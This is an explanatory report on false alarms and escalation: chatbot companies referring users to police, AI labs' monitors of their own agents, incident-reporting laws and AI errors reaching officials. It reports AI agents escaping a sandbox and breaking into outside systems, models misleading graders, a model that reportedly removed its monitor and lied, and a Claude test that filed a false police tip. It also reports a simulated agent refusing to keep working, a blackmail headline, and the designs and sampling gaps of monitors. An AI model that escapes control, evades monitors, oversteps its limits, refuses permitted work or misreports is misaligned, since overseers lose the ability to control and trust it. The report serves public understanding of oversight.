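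Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of any commercial AI weapons detector. Customers could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing their own results. According to Wired's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling*, San Jose, California, requires its police to disclose how accurate their gunshot detectors are, and it appeared to be the only city to do so.

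There are already hints of alert fatigue. SecurityInformed's *ZeroEyes* carries promotional material in which the security director of a West Virginia school district says that staff in a neighbouring district received so many false alarms from an AI gun detector that they ended up ignoring them. This is weak evidence, because he was a ZeroEyes customer speaking second-hand about a different product. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off a trial system that used Wi-Fi signals to look for hidden weapons. The system kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

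### From a chatbot conversation to the police

A company that reviews conversations usually has more time than one that reviews camera images, but its decisions are harder. An officer can search someone to find out whether he has a gun, while a reviewer who reads a violent message has to judge the intent of a user who may be writing a novel, venting or joking.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such messages on ChatGPT. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review each flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. In a small share of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies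 the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reports that the company had described a similar process in 2025 and said it did not refer users to the police for threatening to harm only themselves.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about how to apply the test. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in summer 2025 where they reviewed about ten cases. The company was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, and investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company held that an unannounced police visit could badly distress a young person and their family.

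Two of the cases show how hard it was to decide which users to report. OpenAI reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school and uploaded a map of the school and photographs of himself with a gun. As far as OpenAI's staff know, he has not hurt anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

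In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described gun violence over several days, and some of the staff who read the messages wanted to tell the police. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company considered referring the account to them but found no credible or imminent planning. It banned the account instead.

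According to the police, on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed a teaching assistant and five children at a nearby school before killing herself.

The software had flagged the right account and people had read it, as at Target in 2013, but the case did not meet the company's threshold for a referral. The word "imminent" in the threshold made a miss like this likely. The attack was about eight months away, so even a reviewer who knew it would happen could have decided that the case failed the test.

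Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, and they might have visited her and found no grounds to act. OpenAI has not published the messages, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was. She also got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

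In that letter, sent just over two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria in the preceding months and would now refer the same account. A case can now qualify without the user mentioning a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural specialists help with difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not having alerted the police. The published test still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so the main change is that staff need less evidence to decide that a case meets it.

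### More than 200 referrals, and the missing numbers

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. At that pace, it would make more than 800 a year, at least 27 times its reported earlier rate. OpenAI has not said why the number rose, though the looser criteria are the obvious explanation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company's announcement left out which countries' authorities received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, and how many led to an arrest.

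OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, which puts his arrest in June, so his case can't be one of the 200 or so referrals in the quarter that OpenAI was describing. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

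To calculate the precision of the referrals, someone would need to know how many concerned a real danger. Other numbers would show how well the earlier stages work:

| Number needed | What it would show | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the software flagged | How much staff have to review | Nothing |
| Flags that reviewers escalated | How many flags survive a human reading | Nothing |
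| Referrals to the police | How many people the process exposes to police action | "Over 200" for one quarter |
| Referrals in which the police found a real danger | Precision | Nothing beyond two linked examples |
| Users whom staff reviewed, did not refer, and who then attacked someone | Misses at the last stage | One case, Tumbler Ridge |

Even complete records would leave a wide range of possible values for precision, the share of referrals that involve a real danger. Suppose that out of 200 referrals, the police confirm a danger in 20, rule one out in 80 and never settle the other 100. Precision is between 10%, if all the unsettled cases were harmless, and 60%, if all were dangerous. Arrests are a poor substitute for confirmed dangers, because in some places making a threat is itself a crime. A conviction may prove that someone wrote the words without proving that they would have acted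 on them. If the police stop someone in time, nobody can observe what that person would have done.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including any particular figures. It does publish detailed figures on child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected cases in the first half of 2026. In November, the company announced that a new classifier for child abuse images had found as many abusive images in early tests while flagging 48% fewer images, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Such comparisons are harder for threats, because a reviewer can see whether an image shows abuse but not what a person intends. OpenAI could still count its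 flags and escalations without knowing anybody's intentions.

### Anthropic's two known referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported at least two users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) collects the press accounts. On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

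About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

Ignoring either message would have been hard to justify. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides whether to refer a user, how quickly, or by what threshold, but doesn't argue that the company should have stayed silent. The San Francisco case strengthens that objection because Anthropic was judging a threat against itself. Two cases that reached the newspapers can't show how often Anthropic refers users or how often it is right to do so.

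### What a false alarm costs the person flagged

A false alarm about someone can get them killed. At Kenwood High School, officers shouted at the boys and pointed guns at them, and the boys' safety depended on staying calm. As the police left, one officer told them "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem", according to the lawsuit.

Much of the harm comes later. Allen's grandfather told The Banner that, a month after the incident, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. The Florida pupil was not handcuffed, but the principal wrote to families that he had held an instrument "as if it were a weapon" and asked parents to warn their children against pretending to have a weapon. The pupil had told the officer that he didn't realise how he was holding the instrument.

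A flag can also give officials a legal reason to search someone. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer, told Undark that weapons detectors are "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines". If courts accept that a flag justifies a search, a detector with very low precision could lead to many legal searches of innocent people. Okoh expects more contact between students and the police, which already disproportionately affects Black and Hispanic students.

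When a chatbot company reports someone to the police, that person may not know what it sent or why. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but a successful appeal doesn't stop the police from acting on the report. The Brazilian farmer, who may or may not be guilty, lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son because of the referral.

### The argument over the threshold

After Tumbler Ridge, almost all the pressure on companies was to report more. The victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, and Canada's justice minister threatened legislation. One reason to report more is that a needless police visit is usually a much smaller harm than the murder of eight people, so the threshold rule given earlier implies a low threshold. Another is that the companies hold information nobody else has, since a teenager might tell a chatbot things that a parent or teacher never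 hears.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the stricter approach to flag more innocent people. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he points to automated searches for child abuse images that flagged parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and to no-fly lists that innocent people struggled to get off. A threshold low enough to include Van Rootselaar might well have included the Texas teenager, whose messages seem at least as alarming in press descriptions. Police who receive many such reports may also start to treat them as routine.

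The disagreement depends partly on how often a referral prevents violence, which nobody has published. Most people would probably accept 19 needless referrals for each one that prevents violence, but 19,999 would be much harder to defend, given the harm to innocent people and the lost police time. People are also more likely to remember a missed killer, who makes headlines around the world, than a mistaken police visit over a short story, which the family has little reason to publicise.

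OpenAI has added some responses that stop short of calling the police. From late 2026, ChatGPT can end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence, and the company can pause their accounts and tell the parents of teenagers, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A mistaken flag does less harm if it leads to one of these steps instead of a police report, so the company can act on weaker evidence. But the steps may also do less good when the threat is real, as Van Rootselaar's second account showed. The charity Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

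Leyton-Brown thinks society should regulate these decisions rather than leave them to private companies, much as the National Research Council wanted elected officials to set the threshold for lie detector tests. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national standard for when AI companies must report a user. For now, each company sets its own threshold, and the people it reports have no say in it.

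## How AI developers' monitors page staff, stop work and lead to government reports

AI companies monitor their own AI agents as well as their users. If a company suspects an agent, it can read the agent's logs and switch it off, which is easier than judging a user's intentions. But a false alarm can halt expensive work, and the company may have to report itself to a government if the alarm is correct.

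OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The agents had got out of their sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, during an internal test of hacking ability.

### From classifier to page

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes the chain of monitors that OpenAI set out in October. Small classifiers first read patterns of activity inside the model while it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. A language model then reads the flagged agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If that model also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole episode and can run code to test what happened. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before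 deciding whether to page a person.

The stages that need more computing power examine only what the less demanding ones pass on. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored agents use to run.

The comparison with network logs is probably the most useful second check. The reviewing model and the investigating agent both rely heavily on the transcript, so a misleading transcript could lead both to the wrong conclusion. A network log records a connection regardless of how the transcript describes it.

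OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, to estimate roughly how many problems they missed. If later stages find three real problems in the sample, the classifiers have probably missed about 60 in all. The estimate leaves out any problems that the later stages also miss.

### The 30-minute rule

When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, such as an escape from a sandbox, they page safety, security and research staff. If those staff cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

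Under OpenAI's rule, staff need a reason to let the work continue, so a tired responder who can't reach a conclusion is supposed to stop the agents. This reverses the usual practice in a security centre, where an analyst needs a reason to escalate an alert, and an alert that nobody reads has no effect.

The cost depends on precision. Suppose the monitors send 100 top-priority alerts, staff never dismiss a real one, and they can clear four-fifths of the false ones in time:

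| Share of alerts that are real | Justified pauses | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 |
| 1% | 1 | 20 |

At 1% precision, staff pause 20 harmless jobs for each dangerous one. This is still worthwhile if a pause prevents an escape that would cost more than about 20 pauses. OpenAI has not said what a pause costs, but *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) gives some idea of what an escape costs. It reports outside experts' estimate that the company spent $4–15 million on computing just to investigate the July break-in. The estimate excludes staff time, the harm to Hugging Face and the two weeks in which OpenAI paused some of its training.

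The rule may also weaken after a run of needless pauses. The people who judge the alarm include researchers whose work would stop. They know best what the agents were meant to be doing, but they also have the most to lose from a pause, so they may start to accept weaker evidence as conclusive.

In July, OpenAI described a different order for some long-running sessions, in which a monitor can pause the session first and alert the user, who may resume the work if the alarm was false. This stops a real threat sooner, but every false alarm interrupts a user, and the user who decides whether to resume also wants the job finished.

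### What is known about false alarms

OpenAI does not appear to have published a false alarm rate for these monitors, and Diario TI notes that the October account gave no detection rates either. The closest figure is for an earlier monitor of internal coding agents. AI News reports that it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and none at the highest level, in tens of millions of sessions over five months. That is about seven a day, which a small team could read. Many came from employees testing the monitor, and the count doesn't show how many of the rest were real.

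The paging schedule is better evidence that false alarms are a problem. In August, OpenAI described round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts. By late October, according to Diario TI, the company acknowledged that false alarms prevented it from paging people at all hours about every kind of work. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models could lead to pages at night. Alerts about other work led to pages only during working hours, and OpenAI had turned off paging for employees' use of Codex, its coding agent.

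That is a sensible way to keep staff willing to answer the pages they get, but it slows the response to all other alerts. An alert at eight on a Friday evening could wait 61 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts the 30 minutes from the page, so staff could follow the rule and still leave an agent running all weekend. Diario TI reports that the company is working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes. If there were many false alarms, the pause would stop a lot of harmless work overnight.

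Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, and that for some traffic it reads a sample of only 0.2%. An incident spread over 100 such transcripts would have about an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests happened in this kind of traffic. Sampling spares reviewers many false alarms, but it can't be relied on to stop an agent while it is acting.

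### The July warnings and the replay

OpenAI staff had warnings before the July break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the test continued. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff opened a security incident, fixed the faults they found and restarted the tests. Those leading the response did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

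The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff began the investigation that found the agents were responsible only after another alert on 19 July. As at Target, people received true alarms but did not act on them in time.

The monitors for agent misbehaviour were not running on those tests. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face.

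This is good evidence that the new system would detect the same behaviour again, but weaker evidence that it would detect the next incident, because OpenAI had by then studied this one closely. For its review of past training, the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, and the replayed monitors may have benefited from the same work. The replay also doesn't show the two things that matter most for alert fatigue: how many false alarms the same settings would raise in an ordinary week, and what staff would have done with the alert. Thirty hours of warning is ample on a weekday but could pass unused over a weekend if nobody is paged.

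### The September alert and the 35-second stop

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

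The alarm was correct and the first response was fast, so fatigue doesn't explain the delay. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the model got out, but the run continued for roughly another two hours. It isn't clear whether staff believed the automatic stop had worked, or knew it had failed and had no other quick way to stop the run.

In November, OpenAI announced a central service called Control Room that can stop any research job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a monitor or a person orders a stop, the job stops producing output within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. Stopping a job no longer depends on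 the job's own code, which researchers often change.

Control Room should prevent a repeat of the September failure, but it shortens only the last step. The alert takes 15 minutes and the decision up to 30, so the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total. Control Room could also cause a new kind of false alarm, because the software refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down, which could stop every research job at once. Refusing requests during a breakdown is safer than allowing them, and it gives engineers a strong reason to keep the service reliable.

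### What governments hear

Tom's Hardware also summarises an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of security incidents involving the companies' models. The figure includes both failed and successful attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no harm outside the companies. Some came from exercises that resembled deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The figure therefore combines events that a security centre would separate into true attacks, attack attempts and benign triggers, so it isn't a count of dangerous escapes.

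Governments have sometimes heard late about incidents that affected them. OpenAI agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files, and the company took 84 days to notify the agency that runs it. The figure doesn't show how much of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI knew. If the company discovered the breach late, better detection would have helped more than a stricter reporting deadline.

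In October 2026, the White House's AI task force told Axios that reporting and fixing such incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the story through the Anadolu news agency, notes that the task force did not specify how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to companies that did not report. In one disclosure described in the same report, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

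The government's definition of a control incident leaves companies a lot of discretion. On 16 October, three federal bodies published voluntary practices for these incidents. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* gives their definition, which requires an agent to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls. It is unclear whether twenty visa forms would count as significant. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report incidents that pose an acute national security risk, but it is not law.

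### Three reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws with firmer duties:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
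| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

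A voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines, in days, for reporting without "undue delay". Companies that follow it send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

None of these laws clearly covers the July break-in. Nobody was hurt, so in California the duty to report would depend on the clause about deception. OpenAI found that some of the models involved had tried to mislead the software that graded their work. Lawyers could argue about whether this counts as subverting the developer's controls, and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU code names cyberattacks, but The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the break-in, because OpenAI used it only internally.

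The triggers in the American state laws are so narrow that most of the tens of thousands of incidents would never be reported. The task force's statement, read literally, could cover nearly all of them. If companies sent 20,000 reports, reading them at an hour each would take ten officials about a year.

### Why banks report too much

Banks have had a broad reporting duty for decades. An American bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days, and the government can fine it if it doesn't. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), Előd Takáts, an economist writing for the International Monetary Fund, modelled how such fines affect what the government learns.

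In his model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and judges how suspicious each one looks, but it is never certain. It reports some of them, and the government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. If an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering, the bank pays a fine, whereas a needless report only means extra paperwork. The government also can't verify how suspicious the transaction looked to the bank at the time, so it can't excuse a bank that judged reasonably but was unlucky.

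In a simplified version, the bank files a report when:

chance that the transaction is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of a report

A higher fine therefore lowers the level of suspicion at which the bank reports. Suppose a report costs $100 and the government always finds out in the end. The bank has 1,000 transactions with a 10% chance of being laundering, 20,000 with a 0.5% chance, and a million with a 0.02% chance. The government can investigate 1,000 reports and has no way to tell the strong ones from the weak ones:

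| Fine | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases the government finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $100,000 | 21,000 | 200 | About 10 |
| $1 million | 1,021,000 | 400 | Fewer than 1 |

When the fine is largest, the government has the most criminals in its files but catches the fewest. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In the extreme case, a bank that reports everything gives the government no more information than one that reports nothing. This resembles the cry-wolf effect in operators, but here the reports lose their value because the bank has stopped sorting them, even if nobody gets tired or loses trust.

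Takáts found that American figures fitted his model. Fines and reports had risen sharply, while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This doesn't prove his explanation, since prosecutors' priorities also changed after September 2001.

Reports have kept increasing since then. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks and wants lighter duties for them, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to any further contact from law enforcement. If that rate held across all the banks, about one alert in 600 would have led to such contact. These figures understate how useful the reports are, because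 investigators can search them without contacting the bank.

### How far the model fits AI incidents

The fines in the American state laws are probably too small to produce this effect. Suppose a company expects that reporting an incident will cost it $1 million in legal work and bad publicity, and that the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty for silence is $100,000, so the fine alone would not justify reporting. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, which raises the expected penalty to $60 million. The company would then lose less money on average by reporting anything with more than about a 2% chance of counting as a serious incident. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum, so the real incentive is weaker, but it is still in the direction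 that Takáts described.

The biggest difference from banking is that a bank reports its customers, whereas an AI company reports its own failures, to officials who may then restrict its work. That gives the company a reason to report too little. Australia's 84-day wait looks more like a result of reluctance to report or slow detection than of excessive reporting. Takáts suggested discouraging needless reports with lower fines and a fee for each report, but both would be bad remedies for a company that already prefers not to report.

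Regulators could also verify more than they can in his model. A bank can't easily prove how suspicious a transfer looked at the time, but an AI company can use its logs to show what the monitor flagged, who was paged and what they decided. If the company keeps those records, a regulator can excuse an honest misjudgment and punish concealment, which removes much of the reason to report everything. The regulator would need access to the logs and staff who can read them.

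Over-reporting is most likely where the duty is vague and the penalty unknown, as with the task force's statement. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might report every odd event, particularly after seeing a rival criticised for not reporting. Software could make this easy by drafting a report whenever a monitor raises an alert, and the government would then receive the monitors' false alarms. Narrow triggers such as California's avoid over-reporting, but officials can miss an escape in which nobody was hurt.

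No public figures yet show which problem is larger. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies. A low count could mean that few incidents met the definition or that companies kept quiet about some that did.

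## How a language model's error becomes an intelligence report or a tip to the authorities

A false warning can also reach officials when no detector has raised an alarm. In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship. The chatbot's mistaken answer led the US military to prepare to board the ship.

### The Chinese ship

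CNN first reported the episode in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The article relies on four unnamed people familiar with what happened.

By their account, US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals). Its answer was that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

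The report circulated across the military, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

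The analyst started this chain by choosing to ask the question, then believed the answer and sent the report. No software was screening ships and sounding an alarm.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not comment. TechRadar's *‘It almost started a war’* notes that it is also unclear what checks the report went through and whether the analyst knew about the chatbot's mistake. No one has publicly explained why officials looked again. A routine check may have caught the error, in which case the safeguards worked, though very late. But if someone just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

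One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", though that is one person's judgment. A similar case in 1993 ended less badly. The United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection at a Saudi port, with China's agreement, found none. Human analysts can get a ship's cargo wrong too, but in 1993 there was time for diplomacy.

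A port officer who doubts an alarm can open the container. At sea, the equivalent check was boarding the ship, which was also the action most likely to cause a confrontation, so the evidence had to be sound before anyone boarded.

### Why the error was hard to see

A port can measure how often its radiation monitor raises an alarm for harmless cargo, because thousands of lorries pass through the monitor. Nobody has a comparable figure for a chatbot's answers about ships' manifests. The model's score on a general test wouldn't provide one, because its error rate depends on the question and the material it is given. A chatbot's stated confidence may not help much either, since the language model in Canale's experiment dismissed many real attacks with high confidence.

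Nuclear smuggling is also rare. Suppose analysts ask a chatbot about 10,000 manifests, one of which conceals weapons components, and it wrongly reports such components in 0.5% of the others. The analysts would get about 50 false findings and at most one true one. The finding would deserve more weight if analysts already suspected the ship because of other intelligence, but whether they did isn't publicly known.

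The standard format then made the finding look better supported than it was. Military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable, according to Ynetnews. Officials discovered that AI had helped prepare the report only when they examined it closely, which suggests that it carried no clear label. The report had lost its **provenance**, the record of where each claim came from. The chatbot had already blended public and secret sources, so a reader might have struggled to tell which source, if any, supported the claim about the cargo.

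Circulation can make this worse, because other offices may repeat a report's claim in their own briefings, and someone who reads it in three documents may think three sources agree. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a ship is carrying weapons components, and a report like this one is 50 times as likely to appear if the ship is carrying them as if it isn't. The report should raise the officer's estimate to about 5%. An officer who mistakes three copies for three independent reports would arrive at more than 99%.

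The published accounts do not show that anyone made this mistake about the Chinese ship. But a chatbot that searches government databases could find an earlier AI-written report and use it as evidence for a new one. To the second analyst, the earlier report would look like confirmation.

Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools, with no common rules for verifying their output. Several veteran intelligence officials said that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily, a form of automation bias. One source said that this was not the only such error, but the reports give no count.

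The Pentagon has encouraged heavy use of AI. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the department promoting the platform for "deep research" and for formatting documents, roughly the two jobs the analyst gave to AI. Nobody has said that the analyst used GenAI.mil. With so many users, even a low rate of serious errors could produce many false reports.

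### The Philadelphia murder tip

In the ship case, a person sent the report, but a model with access to email or the web can also contact the authorities itself.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The test had it invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

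Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect and that Claude had left the name and contact fields blank. An investigator would probably have noticed both problems, but might have spent time on the tip before noticing them.

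Anthropic said that, judging from the transcript, Claude seemed to be writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis could change its view. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company attributed most of the incidents it disclosed that day to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because no restriction was blocking Claude. A gap in the instructions seems a better explanation, since whoever wrote them had probably not considered that an example on a police page would be a false statement to the police.

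The tip did little harm. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* relays a report by Ars Technica that the email went to a spam folder, so nobody read it. Staff normally review tips by hand before passing them on. The police did not explain why the filter caught this one. The filter may have caught it by luck, and might also discard a true tip from a nervous witness who leaves the contact fields blank.

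The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. According to the police timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and reported it on 7 October. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* says this was reportedly the first known case of an AI agent giving the authorities a false tip. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, because police can't easily tell such a tip from the many useless ones that people send.

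Anthropic disclosed a related mistake at the same time. In another test, it had asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the form on the real website.

### The vending machine and the FBI

An earlier experiment shows how a model can wrongly conclude that it has found a crime. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each model ordered stock, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee mentioned in its instructions.

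In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed too early that its orders had arrived, and failed to restock the machine. It then decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. The simulation kept charging the fee, so the model concluded that someone was stealing from a closed business and tried to report a financial cybercrime to the FBI by email. When the simulation prompted it to continue working, it refused and insisted that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. The emails reached no one because the business was simulated.

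The charge was real within the simulation and legitimate, much like a benign trigger. The model had made its mistake several steps earlier and based its later reasoning on it without checking it. An FBI agent who received only the final email would have seen a complaint about unauthorised charges, with no mention of the late delivery that led to it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made more money on average than any other model or the one human participant in the experiment, so good average performance did not rule out an occasional run like this. Backlund and Petersson ran each model only five times, which is too few to estimate how rare such runs are, and newer models may behave differently.

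### When models report wrongdoing unprompted

Other tests give models evidence of wrongdoing that is real within the scenario and check whether they report it without being asked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes one from May 2025. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional drug company, where it found manipulated clinical trial data. The model sent detailed documentation to the Food and Drug Administration, the financial regulator and a newsroom.

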